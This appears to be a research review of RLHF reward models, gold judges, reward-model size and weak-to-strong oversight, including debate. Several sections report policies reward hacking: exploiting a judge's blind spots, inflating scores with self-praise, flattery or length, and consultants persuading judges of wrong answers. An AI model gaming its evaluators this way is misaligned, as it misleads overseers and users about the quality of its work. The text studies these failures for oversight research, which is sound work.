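A gold judge that always gives the same answer is also more consistent than a group of people. To test whether this matters, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, simulated 13 annotators by giving several commercial language models different prompts and examples, then reversed 25% of the preference labels at random. Labelling 1,000 pairs this way cost $6, about a fiftieth of what crowdworkers charged.

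The policies and reward models all started from LLaMA 7B after supervised fine-tuning. The team trained them on preferences from people, from the noisy simulation or from a single GPT-4 prompt. It then graded each policy with the same kind of annotator that had supplied its training preferences, but left out the random reversals for the simulated group. Win rates rose and then fell as optimisation continued with people and with the noisy simulation, but they did not fall with the single GPT-4 prompt.

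A researcher who used only GPT-4 would have concluded that much more optimisation was safe. GPT-4 also made best-of-1024 look far better than PPO, whereas people preferred the PPO policy. GPT-4's judgements matched people's about as often as the simulated group's did, so checking its accuracy would not have revealed the problem.

The annotations differed in consistency. A single annotation contradicted the majority of three others 35% of the time for people and 43% for the noisy simulation, but only 10% for GPT-4. Dubois and colleagues suggest that inconsistent labels produce a less accurate reward model, which gives the policy more errors to exploit. Over-optimisation can also happen without label noise, as it did in Gao and colleagues' experiment with noise-free labels. Noise may not have been necessary there because even their largest proxy had less than half as many parameters as the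 reward model in AlpacaFarm.

The simulation was much better at ranking training methods than at producing a good policy. Dubois and colleagues ranked models by simulated win rate and by human win rate, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.98. The correlation fell to 0.94 among only the models they had trained themselves, which left out some models that were easy to rank. But a PPO policy trained on the noisy simulated labels won only 43% of human comparisons with an older OpenAI model, slightly less than the 44% won by the model it started from.

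| Source of the preference labels | Win rate with human graders |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 44% |
| Noisy simulated annotators, then PPO | 43% |
| Single GPT-4 prompt, then PPO | 50% |
| People, then PPO | 55% |

The noise that made the simulation realistic also made its labels worse for training. A researcher could use the noisy simulation to choose a method and then collect human labels to train the final model. The tests used simple, single-turn requests and one starting model, so the ranking of methods may not hold for harder tasks.

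### When the gold score rises for the wrong reason

In each of these experiments, a falling gold score is the warning sign. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found that this sign does not always appear. Their gold judge, OpenAI's open-weight reasoning model gpt-oss-120b, rated responses from 0 to 9, and Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters learned to predict its ratings.

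Some of these judges gave a rating immediately. Others first learned to reproduce the gold judge's written reasoning (distillation), then trained with GRPO to predict its rating. The researchers ruled out Qwen3 as the gold judge because it might have favoured judges from its own family.

They used the judges to train three policies with GRPO: Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Qwen2.5 7B Instruct and Qwen3 4B Instruct. Whole-number ratings often tie, so the reward was the average of all possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one. If a judge gives a probability of 0.6 to a rating of 7 and 0.4 to a rating of 8, the reward is 7.4. Training ran for up to 1,200 steps, and the gold judge graded the policies on 1,000 new prompts.

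With non-reasoning judges, the result resembled the 2022 experiment. Most policies eventually earned the maximum rating from the judge that trained them, while the gold judge's ratings rose and then fell. Larger judges delayed the fall and generally raised the peak, but none of them, including the 14-billion-parameter judge, prevented the fall. A KL penalty didn't prevent it either.

When the training judges were distilled reasoning models of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold judge's ratings kept rising. The table compares several judges on a scale of agreement where 100 is perfect and 0 is chance.

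| Judge that supplied the reward | Agreement with the gold judge | Did the gold score reveal over-optimisation? |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, non-reasoning | 87.8 | yes |
| 14B, non-reasoning, with the gold judge's grading criteria | 89.7 | yes |
| 8B, reasoning, trained with GRPO only | 86.0 | yes |
| 4B, reasoning, distilled | 85.9 | no |
| 8B, reasoning, distilled | 89.3 | no |

A judge's agreement with the gold judge on a fixed set of responses did not reliably predict the gold scores of policies trained against it. The distilled 4-billion-parameter judge agreed with the gold judge slightly less often than the 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge, yet its policies earned much higher gold scores. Judges that learned from shorter reasoning produced policies with lower gold scores, and a distilled judge with 1.7 billion parameters was too weak to prevent a decline in gold scores.

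Liu and colleagues read the responses and found that the policies had earned these scores by exploiting weaknesses in the gold judge, not by answering users better. The Llama policy exploited the judge consistently in the 100 or so responses they inspected. They rewrote the judge's instructions several times to counter the exploit, but it continued to work. Without reading the responses, they would have had only the scores, which suggested that distillation had solved the problem.

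The exploit also worked on Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares a model's responses with a baseline's. The Llama policy scored 89.6% in creative writing, close to the 92.4% scored by OpenAI's much stronger o3, but only 39.1% on hard prompts. Another Llama policy, which the team trained with a judge that compared pairs of responses, scored 90.8% in creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts.

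GPT-4.1 grades differently from the gold judge and used different prompts, but both judges come from OpenAI, so the benchmark is not a fully independent check. The experiment doesn't show whether judges from other developers have the same weakness. The two Qwen policies did worse on the benchmark, so the result also depended on the policy's starting model.

One plausible explanation is that a judge trained on the gold judge's reasoning also learns some of its blind spots. A policy that exploits one of these shared blind spots would then fool both judges. The non-reasoning judges had weaknesses that the gold judge didn't share, so it could detect when a policy exploited them.

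### True quality, bias and noise

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a formula that makes this explanation more precise. They study training in which a judge scores responses against written criteria, called a rubric, and divide its score J into three parts:

J = true quality + bias + noise.

Bias is the extra score the judge gives for features such as length or flattery, beyond what they contribute to quality. They define reward hacking as a rise in average bias during training while average true quality stays level or falls.

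The same formula applies to the gold judge. If noise averages to zero, true quality cancels when one judge's score is subtracted from the other's:

average J(training) − average J(gold) = average bias(training) − average bias(gold).

Suppose training leads the training judge to overrate the policy's responses by 3 points and the gold judge to overrate them by 2.5. Their scores differ by only half a point, although both are much too high. The gap measures only the bias that the judges don't share, so a small gap is reassuring only if there is some other reason to trust the gold judge. Averaging the scores of several reward models likewise doesn't remove the bias they share.

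Wang and colleagues added a known bias to the reward to test its effect. A Qwen3.5 27B judge graded responses from a Qwen3 4B policy, and a second copy of the judge added 0.5 to the reward whenever a response contained a chosen feature. The features were particular words, blessing phrases, self-praise and a particular format. They used the score without the bonus as the reference for quality, and tested each feature on an instruction-following dataset and a healthcare dataset.

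The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight runs. This took from 68 training steps, for blessing phrases in healthcare, to 478, for self-praise in instruction-following. Features that already appeared more often in good responses tended to spread sooner, probably because training rewarded them along with the good answers. Once discovered, most features spread quickly. The required format spread more slowly, and the policy could produce it only 66% of the time even when asked.

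The damage was clearest on tests close to the training task. The policy trained on instruction-following scored 33.3 on IFBench, which tests whether responses obey checkable instructions, but 23.7 when trained with a bonus for self-praise. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares responses, its score rose from 8.5 to 10.5 with the bonus. A researcher relying on Arena-Hard would therefore have preferred the model that was worse at following instructions. Wang and colleagues suggest that Arena-Hard's judge may share some of the preferences that the policy learned to satisfy.

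Their reference score is also an imperfect measure of quality, because the judge has biases even without the bonus. The design can show the effect of the bias the researchers added, but it would not reveal any bias that both copies of the judge share.

### What carries over to people

With a gold judge, researchers can measure how well a training method recovers the labeller's preferences. Because the same model labels and grades, a failure can't come from a difference between the labeller's and grader's preferences. The design is therefore useful for comparing reward-model sizes or numbers of labels, and the close match between simulated and human rankings in AlpacaFarm suggests that such comparisons often carry over to people. The exact gain and the best point to stop training are less likely to carry over, since both changed with the consistency of the labels.

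The experiment can't test whether the gold judge's preferences match people's. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) used a gold judge that predicted human choices correctly on 75.2% of validation pairs. Some of the remaining disagreement is unavoidable, because people also disagree with one another. But any consistent bias in the judge would affect both the labels and the final grades, so a policy that exploited it would appear to succeed.

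A gold judge may also be trained on labels that people didn't choose directly. The gold judge in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) learned from an ordering of responses implied by an existing dataset, without people explicitly comparing each pair. Human labels can also be misleading. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball, and note that their design leaves out this kind of error, in which the labels don't reflect what people want.

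Agreement with people measured before training is also weak evidence that a judge will score the trained policy's responses correctly. A judge may agree with people on three quarters of ordinary pairs and still give top marks to responses that exploit it, and validation won't reveal this if the validation set contains no such responses. Human comparisons are most informative on the trained policy's responses. A researcher could use the gold judge to plot the whole curve and have people compare the starting policy, the checkpoint with the highest gold score and the final checkpoint. If people don't prefer the checkpoint with the highest gold score to the starting policy, the rise in the gold score isn't evidence of an improvement that people would notice.

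## Why reward model and policy often differ in size

The largest InstructGPT policy had 175 billion parameters, but its reward model had 6 billion. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a review of the method, describes the reward model as "usually much smaller than the language model". Some later projects used a reward model larger than the policy. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), NVIDIA trained policies with 8 and 14 billion parameters against a reward model with 72 billion. The choice depends on how much memory the training algorithm needs and on how much a larger reward model improves the policy.

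### InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model

Ouyang and colleagues said they used only 6-billion-parameter reward models because this saved a lot of compute and because training a 175-billion-parameter one could be unstable.

The instability mattered mainly because the value model started as a copy of the reward model and so had the same size. PPO uses the value model's predictions at every token, so a badly trained value model can distort the whole update.

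According to the paper's appendix, the larger reward models might reach a lower validation loss. But in preliminary experiments, the 6-billion-parameter models trained stably across a wide range of learning rates and produced equally strong policies.

The team also used the same reward model for its policies with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters, which made it easier to see the effect of policy size. In Huang and colleagues' summarisation experiment, both models changed size together, so this effect was harder to see.

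### Memory for a 70-billion-parameter policy

A common training setup needs about 16 bytes of memory for each parameter it updates. The working copy of the parameter and its gradient take 2 bytes each, a more precise copy takes 4, and the Adam optimiser's two running averages together take 8. A frozen parameter needs only its 2-byte working copy. The table applies these figures to a policy with 70 billion parameters, assuming the value model starts from the reward model.

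| Model | Bytes per parameter | With a 7B reward model (GB) | With a 70B reward model (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | 16 | 1,120 | 1,120 |
| Value model | 16 | 112 | 1,120 |
| Reference copy | 2 | 140 | 140 |
| Reward model | 2 | 14 | 140 |
| **PPO total** | | **1,386** | **2,520** |
| **GRPO total (no value model)** | | **1,274** | **1,400** |

PPO would need at least 18 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each for the smaller reward model, and at least 32 for the larger one. Real runs need more because the table leaves out the memory used to store intermediate results while a model processes and generates text.

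The larger reward model adds 126 gigabytes of memory itself, and the value model copied from it adds another 1,008. A small reward model therefore saves much less if the value model isn't copied from it. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) started the value model from the SFT model, which made it as large as the policy. With a value model that large, PPO would need 2,394 gigabytes in total even if the reward model had only 7 billion parameters.

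GRPO has no value model, so replacing the 7-billion-parameter reward model with the 70-billion one increases memory by 10%, compared with 82% for PPO. This helps explain how the NVIDIA team could use a reward model several times larger than its policies. The team used GRPO without a KL penalty, so it didn't need a reference copy of the policy either. By the same count, a 14-billion-parameter policy and a 72-billion-parameter reward model need 368 gigabytes. PPO with a KL penalty and a value model copied from the reward model would need 1,548 gigabytes.

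### What a reasoning judge adds

A frozen judge takes about as much memory as a reward model of the same size, but it needs more computation if it writes out its reasoning. Suppose a GRPO step uses 128 prompts with eight 500-token responses to each. The policy generates about half a million tokens. A judge that writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning about each response generates about a million more. If the judge is as large as the policy, generation takes about three times as much computation as it would without the judge.

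Comparing responses in pairs can take much more compute than scoring each one separately. Eight responses form 28 pairs, so judging each pair in both orders, to cancel any preference for the first or second position, takes 56 judgements per prompt instead of eight.

Researchers can avoid this extra computation by using a judge that doesn't write out its reasoning. Lee and colleagues asked a judge to rate a response from 1 to 10 and used the probability-weighted average rating as the reward. Liu and colleagues later used the same kind of average. For software repairs, Wang and colleagues asked a 72-billion-parameter judge whether a proposed change matched the known solution and used the probability of "yes" as the reward.

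However, leaving out the reasoning can make the judge less accurate. When Lee and colleagues used language models to label pairs, asking the models to reason first consistently improved their agreement with people. The judge only has to label the dataset once. Labelling 60,000 pairs in both orders, with 1,000 tokens of reasoning each time, takes 120 million tokens. The reward model trained on those labels can then score responses without generating any text.

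### Accuracy per doubling

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) gave an early estimate of how much size improves a reward model's accuracy in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, the OpenAI experiment that Huang and colleagues later reproduced. They trained seven reward models with between 160 million and 13 billion parameters on 8,000 to 64,000 human comparisons. Doubling model size raised validation accuracy by about 1.8 percentage points, and doubling the data raised it by about 1.1. The largest model is about 6.3 doublings bigger than the smallest, which at that rate adds about 11 points.

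Larger reward models were also better at detecting small changes in meaning. When the researchers swapped people's roles in a summary, the 1.3-billion-parameter reward model scored the original higher 92.9% of the time, and the 6.7-billion-parameter model did so 97.2% of the time. But the larger model was still biased towards longer summaries. When a person improved a summary by shortening it, the 6.7-billion-parameter model scored the improved version higher only 62.6% of the time, while human evaluators preferred it 76.4% of the time.

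If the same trend held for InstructGPT, going from 6 to 175 billion parameters would add almost nine points to the reward model's accuracy. Disagreement among the contractors may prevent a gain that large. The reward models were already 72.4% accurate, close to the 73% of comparisons on which two contractors agreed.

The best possible predictor would always choose the response that most contractors preferred. If every comparison were equally difficult, 73% agreement between pairs of contractors would imply a maximum accuracy of about 84%. If the contractors were unanimous on some comparisons and evenly split on the rest, the maximum would be only 73%. The possible improvement from a larger reward model is therefore between almost nothing and about 11 percentage points.

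The summarisation experiment measured how size affects a reward model's accuracy. Its policy, reward model and value model were all the same size, so it doesn't show how much a policy gains from a reward model larger than itself.

### Reward models with 13 and 70 billion parameters

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, tested this with a 13-billion-parameter policy from the Tulu 2 series, which the Allen Institute for AI built from Llama 2. They trained reward models from the 13- and 70-billion-parameter Tulu 2 models. At each size, they trained one on UltraFeedback, a set of about 61,000 pairs with machine-generated labels, and another on a mixture of UltraFeedback and five other datasets.

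| Reward model | RewardBench | Best-of-16 | GSM8K after PPO | AlpacaEval 2 after PPO | Average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 56.9 | 53.0 | 26.1 | 62.2 |
| 13B, mixture | 79.8 | 58.3 | 51.0 | 25.7 | 61.6 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 61.1 | 58.0 | 26.7 | 62.8 |
| 70B, mixture | 73.9 | 60.6 | 51.5 | 31.6 | 61.8 |

The policy started at 46.0 on GSM8K, a test of school math problems, and at 56.8 on average across all tests. With UltraFeedback, the larger reward model raised the final GSM8K score by five points but the overall average by only 0.6.

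Much of the improvement in mathematics doesn't show in the average, which covers six categories. GSM8K is one of two tests in the reasoning category, so five extra points on it add only about 0.4 to the average. A developer who cares mainly about mathematics could reasonably choose the larger reward model, while one building a general assistant would gain little from it. Ivison and colleagues recommend a large reward model for the best performance but note that the 13-billion-parameter one does almost as well when compute is limited.

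The larger reward models were also more useful when the team trained on prompts from GSM8K's own training set, where the team's best policy reached 62%. The 13-billion-parameter reward model trained on UltraFeedback gave worse results with mathematics prompts than with UltraFeedback prompts, possibly because it generalised poorly to new kinds of prompt.

A larger reward model didn't guarantee a successful run, though. For an 8-billion-parameter policy built from Llama 3, replacing an 8-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one raised the average score from 64.9 to 65.8. When the team then added more mathematics and coding prompts, the average fell to 58.9, below the policy's starting average of 61.3.

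### Reward models with 9 and 32 billion parameters

Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, found a similar pattern with GLM models from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. They trained 9- and 32-billion-parameter reward models on the same data and used each to train a 9-billion-parameter policy. The table shows results for PPO with four responses per prompt.

| Test | Before PPO | 9B reward model | 32B reward model |
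|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 48.2 | 51.4 | 53.5 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 27.8 | 30.1 | 32.6 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 21.0 | 24.0 | 24.3 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 85.3 | 85.0 | 86.5 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 71.4 | 71.0 | 70.4 |

The larger reward model gave better results on all four reasoning tests, though the gain in programming was tiny. On AlignBench, a Chinese-language test of how well responses satisfy users, the policy trained with the smaller reward model did clearly better. Hou and colleagues suggest that the larger reward model may have overfitted noise in the preference labels.

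They also compared PPO with GRPO for both reward models, using four or 16 responses per prompt. The two algorithms' average scores never differed by more than 0.3 points. In this setup, researchers could have removed the value model, which uses a lot of memory, without noticeably hurting performance.

The same experiment also tested another use of extra compute, generating more responses per prompt. With GRPO, four responses per prompt and the 9-billion-parameter reward model, the average was 52.0. Using the 32-billion-parameter reward model raised it to 53.6, while keeping the smaller one and generating 16 responses raised it to 53.1. By a common rule of thumb, a model performs two calculations per parameter for each token it reads or writes, and six for each token it trains on. By that estimate, the larger reward model increased total computation by about 43%, whereas the extra responses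 quadrupled it. The larger reward model therefore achieved a higher average with less added computation, although half a point is a small difference.

Larger policies gained less from training. With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average improvement on reasoning tests fell from 4.4 points for the 9-billion-parameter policy to 1.9 for the 200-billion-parameter policy. The reward model may have been too small for the largest policy, but gains also shrank as policies grew when the reward model had 200 billion parameters. Another likely reason is that a stronger policy makes fewer mistakes that training can correct.

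### A small reward model that encouraged longer answers

Wang and colleagues trained reward models from the 7-, 14-, 32- and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 Instruct on 82,000 preference pairs, then used them to train a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. The reward models' RewardBench scores were fairly close, rising from 92.0 for the smallest to 95.2 for the largest.

The trained policies differed more. The team graded them on Arena-Hard with and without style control, a statistical adjustment for features such as length and formatting. The 72-billion-parameter reward model produced the best policy under style control. The policy trained with the smallest reward model, which had 7 billion parameters, scored much better without the adjustment than with it, because during training it tended to raise its reward by writing longer answers. Answer length stayed much more stable with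 the 72-billion-parameter reward model.

Accuracy on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition was also about 3% higher with the largest reward model than with the smallest. Results on programming tests differed by less than 1%.

The small reward model also needed more careful training settings. In an early experiment with it, the best checkpoint before training collapsed came at step 350. The researchers then limited rewards to between −1 and 1 and averaged the loss within each response before averaging across responses, which reduced the influence of long answers. With these changes, the best checkpoint came at step 950. The Arena-Hard score rose from 46.6 to 50.8, though AIME 2025 accuracy fell slightly.

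With the 72-billion-parameter reward model and an 8-billion-parameter policy, training was stable without these changes or a KL penalty. A developer who uses a small reward model may therefore spend part of the savings on extra runs to find settings that work.

### Why the results differ

Performance on mathematics improved with a larger reward model in all three studies of trained policies. A reward model needs some mathematical skill to recognise a wrong solution, and larger models usually have more of it. Performance on programming barely changed, possibly because a reward model can't run the code it scores. Even a large one may miss errors that a simple test would catch.

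For general conversation, whether a larger reward model helps may depend on label quality. A larger model can fit real preferences more closely, but it can also fit labelling mistakes. Gao and colleagues avoided this problem by using noise-free labels from a gold judge, and larger reward models did better throughout their experiment. The NVIDIA team removed pairs from one of its main datasets when annotators rated the two responses about equally good. Those pairs probably had some of the least reliable labels, so removing them may have helped the larger reward models.

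The choice of test could also explain why Hou and colleagues' smaller reward model did better on AlignBench, which a language model grades. If that grader favours long answers, a small reward model that encourages length could appear to produce the better policy, just as the 7-billion-parameter reward model appeared to on Arena-Hard before the adjustment for style. Hou and colleagues' explanation, that the larger model had overfitted noise, is also plausible. Grading the same policies with style control would help distinguish between these explanations.

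A better reward model usually improves results on direct tests of the reward model more than it improves the policy. Ivison and colleagues' 70-billion-parameter reward model raised the best-of-16 average by 4.2 points over the 13-billion one, but raised the average after PPO by only 0.6. The best-of-16 average covers fewer tests, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but Hou and colleagues found a similar gap on reasoning tests. Best-of-N only requires the reward model to score a good response above the others already generated. In reinforcement learning, the policy must also learn to produce good responses reliably, and it may instead learn to produce responses that the reward model mistakenly scores highly.

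### Small reward models with better data

A developer can also spend money on preference data instead of a larger reward model. On RewardBench 2, the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model scored eight points higher than the best reward model that Malik and colleagues trained from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 Instruct. A well-trained small model can therefore beat one almost nine times its size, though the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of preference data because the two teams also used different training methods.

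A benchmark lead like this may not produce a better policy. In Ivison and colleagues' experiment, the 13-billion-parameter reward model trained on the mixture scored six points higher on RewardBench than the 70-billion-parameter one trained on UltraFeedback. But it was worse at choosing among 16 responses, and the policy trained with it scored seven points lower on GSM8K. The additional data raised the smaller model's benchmark score but did not make it as effective as the larger one in training.

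Razin and colleagues' results are more encouraging for small reward models because they include trained policies. The 3-billion-parameter GRM-Llama-3.2-3B scored 16 points higher on RewardBench than the 8-billion-parameter RM-Tulu-V2-8B, and it produced larger gains in true quality for four of the six policies. However, the gold judge was also a reward model, so people might have ranked the policies differently.

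### The size of the labelling model

In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a language model labels the preference pairs, and its size can be chosen separately from the reward model's. A large labeller doesn't add to the memory needed for reinforcement learning, because labelling finishes before that stage begins.

Lee and colleagues tested how labeller size affects summarisation of Reddit posts. The policy and the reward model both started from the extra-small version of Google's PaLM 2, and the labeller was either the large version or another extra-small one. Everything else stayed the same, so any difference should come from the labels. Human evaluators then compared the trained policies' summaries with those of the SFT model.

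| Source of feedback | How it reached the policy | Preferred to the SFT model |
|---|---|---|
| People | through a reward model | 73% |
| Large labeller | through a reward model | 71% |
| Extra-small labeller | through a reward model | 68% |
| Extra-small labeller | directly, as a rating | 74% |

The much larger labeller improved the result by only three points, and the policy still improved greatly with a labeller no larger than itself. However, smaller labellers were more likely to prefer a response because of its position in the prompt. Lee and colleagues reduced this effect by showing each pair in both orders and averaging the results.

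The way feedback reached the policy seems to have mattered more than the labeller's size. When people compared the two policies trained with the extra-small labeller, they preferred the one trained directly on its ratings to the one trained through a reward model 60% of the time. Direct ratings avoid the problem that a reward model becomes less reliable as the policy changes, but the labeller has to run throughout training. Lee and colleagues used the smaller model for direct ratings to save compute.

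In the summarisation test, the extra-small labeller and the policy were different checkpoints of the same size, because the labeller had been trained to follow instructions and the policy had been fine-tuned on Reddit summaries. In the helpful dialogue test, the labeller and the starting policy were the same checkpoint. People preferred the policy trained on the labeller's direct ratings to the starting model 66% of the time, so a model's ratings can improve its own responses on this task without a larger model.

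## Using a weaker model to oversee a stronger one

Lee and colleagues used a small model for direct ratings to save compute, but other researchers choose a small supervisor because it is weak. RLHF relies on people being able to tell good responses from bad ones, and they may lose that ability as models come to outperform them. This is hard to study directly because researchers would need correct answers to questions that people can't answer. They can instead have a weak model stand in for people and supervise a stronger model on questions with known answers. In the gold-judge design, the stronger model stands in for people.

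### A supervisor, a student and a ceiling

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) tested this idea at OpenAI with pretrained models from the GPT-4 family. The largest had about ten million times the pretraining compute of the smallest. The team fine-tuned a small model, the weak supervisor, on correct labels and had it label new examples. They then fine-tuned a large model, the strong student, on those labels, including the mistaken ones. They also fine-tuned a large model on correct labels and used its accuracy as the ceiling for comparison.

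A student that copied its supervisor perfectly would be no more accurate than the supervisor. But a large model may already know how to do the task from pretraining, in which case the weak labels only have to show which task to do. Burns and colleagues measured how far the student got with the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

If the supervisor is 60% accurate and the ceiling is 84%, a student with 72% accuracy has gained 12 of the 24 available points, so the PGR is 50%. With a PGR of 10%, the student would be 62.4% accurate. The PGR is unreliable when the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling is small. If the supervisor scores 70% and the ceiling is 72%, an error of one point in the student's accuracy changes the PGR by 50 points.

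### Language tasks, chess and reward modelling

The experiments covered 22 language datasets, a set of chess puzzles and the comparisons that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models. The language datasets included questions about ethics, common sense and the sentiment of a text.

| Task | PGR with ordinary fine-tuning | What improved it |
|---|---|---|
| Language tasks | above 20%, and often above 50% for the largest students | rewarding the student's confidence in its own predictions |
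| Chess puzzles | near zero with the smallest supervisors, above 40% for some small gaps | passing labels through models of intermediate size |
| Reward modelling | usually about 10%, almost never above 20% | training the student to predict the text of the responses first |

On the language tasks, the team added a term to the loss that strengthened the student's own confident predictions, even when they contradicted the weak labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%.

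Reward modelling is the task closest to RLHF, and it had the poorest results. Training first on the text of the responses, without the preference labels, raised the PGR by roughly 10 to 20 points. Also stopping training at the best moment brought it to between 30% and 40%. But the team found that moment by checking the student against the correct labels, which researchers wouldn't have if they depended on a weak supervisor.

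The length of training matters because the student gradually learns the supervisor's mistakes. When the student was much stronger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training data.

Burns and colleagues leave open why reward modelling went so badly. One possible reason is that pretraining text contains many examples of sentiment and common sense but few of the particular choices that ChatGPT's labellers made. They also didn't train policies with these reward models, and even a student with a high PGR might have errors that a policy could exploit.

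### Where the analogy with people fails

Burns and colleagues say their results may be too optimistic, partly because future models will probably be very good at predicting what people say, having learned from so much human text. A model trained on human labels could therefore learn to reproduce human judgements, errors included. The students in their experiments had no similar practice at imitating small models. Larger students agreed with their supervisors' errors less often than smaller ones did, but this may not hold when the supervisor is a person.

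The students' pretraining data also contained examples, at least indirectly, of people performing many of the tasks. Superhuman abilities would not appear in human text in the same way and might be harder to bring out. As a partial check, the team used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to supervise newer vision models that had been trained on unlabeled images. The students still did much better than AlexNet, but all of these models were far below human ability.

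*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), a later mathematical analysis of reward-model training, similarly assumes that pretraining has already taught the strong model which features matter for each task. Its results don't cover strong models that lack this knowledge.

*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) gives another reason to doubt the reward-modelling results. It trains a supervisor, a student and a ceiling model on preferences from one domain, then evaluates weak-to-strong reward models after the preferences shift. Gains in the original domain may not carry over. This is a serious problem for RLHF because the policy's responses change throughout training.

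According to *Allspark* (2026), newer methods that don't train the strong model to copy the weak model's answers often transfer only what the weak model learned in a particular stage of training. One of them compares a small model's probabilities before and after reinforcement learning and uses their log-ratio as a reward for the large model's responses. This log-ratio is the implicit reward that Christian and colleagues used to compare Gemma and Llama.

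### Debate about a text the judge can't see

Researchers can also help the weak judge instead of hoping that the student will become more accurate than the labels it was trained on. In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two copies of a strong model argue for opposing answers and a weaker judge picks one. Researchers hope that each debater will expose the other's false claims. They usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge can question it.

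*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested both methods on QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions on science-fiction stories of about 7,000 tokens. Each question had one correct and one wrong answer. The debaters could read the story, but the judge could not. A program marked quotations as verified if they matched the text, so the judge knew which were real.

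GPT-4-Turbo argued each side for three rounds, choosing the most persuasive of 16 drafts each time. Consultants argued for the wrong answer half the time.

| Help for the judge | Model judges | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

Model judges that could read the story were 92.5% accurate. By Burns and colleagues' measure, debate recovered about 62% of the accuracy gap between judges without the story and judges with it, while consultancy recovered about 13%.

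The model judges ranked the methods in the same order as the human judges did, but debate beat consultancy by 22 points with model judges and by 10 with human judges. The two groups answered partly different questions, which could explain some of this discrepancy.

More persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made it less accurate. The consultant result is a warning for RLHF, where a policy learns to write responses that the judge approves of, usually with no opponent to point out its mistakes. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer, as chatbot users often do, is in much the same position as a judge in consultancy.

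### Judges with less ability

In Khan and colleagues' main tournament, GPT-4-Turbo was both the judge and one of the debaters. As judge, it was weaker only because it couldn't read the story. Such a judge can use whatever a debater quotes, and giving it the text would remove its disadvantage. A less capable judge might be unable to follow the argument even with all the information.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested judges that had less information than the debaters or were weaker models. The Google DeepMind team used Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debater and consultant on nine tasks with 128 questions each. The judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. In three tasks, the judge could not see a text that the debaters could. In the other six, it had the same information as the debaters. These six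 included mathematics, logic and graduate-level science, and one task with images, which only Gemini 1.5 Pro could judge.

Debate gave better results than consultancy in every type of task. When the team hid a text from the judges, debate also beat answering without help for every judge except Gemma 7B. But each judge did best when it read the text itself.

When the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate was of little use:

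| Judge | Debate compared with answering alone |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | worse |
| GPT-3.5 | better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | no significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | worse |

GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro are the most informative judges because Gemma 7B was probably too weak to learn much from the debates, and Gemini 1.5 Pro was as capable as the debaters. The only positive result is weak evidence, since a p-value of 0.037 could easily arise by chance when a study makes this many comparisons. The large benefit that Khan and colleagues found may therefore depend on hiding the text.

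Kenton and colleagues suggest that training might improve the judges, because developers train models to answer questions far more often than to judge debates. Their debaters weren't trained to debate either, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if debaters learned from the judge's verdicts.

The team also looked at cases where the consultant argued for the answer it would have given on its own. The judges believed it about equally often whether it was right or wrong. Training a policy on these verdicts would do little to correct its mistakes. When a debater argued the other side, the judges caught far more wrong answers but rejected a few more correct ones.

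Two experiments from 2026 suggest that the best way to help a judge depends on its ability and on what it has to decide. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 worked through their disagreement step by step instead of debating. The weakest judge did 6.3% better on average with this method than with debate, while two stronger judges did 3.7% and 2.8% worse. The experiment used only one pair of models, both well behind the strongest available at the time.

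*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) is closer to RLHF because it uses the judge's verdicts as reward labels. The judge receives a problem and a stronger model's proposed answer. In debate, it also receives a critic's position or argument. The paper reports that debate helps weak judges.

### Solutions that a small model can check

Judging also becomes easier if the strong model learns to write answers that are easy to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried this at OpenAI with school mathematics problems. The strong model, the prover, wrote solutions, and a verifier with about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute scored them. Both models came from the GPT-4 family.

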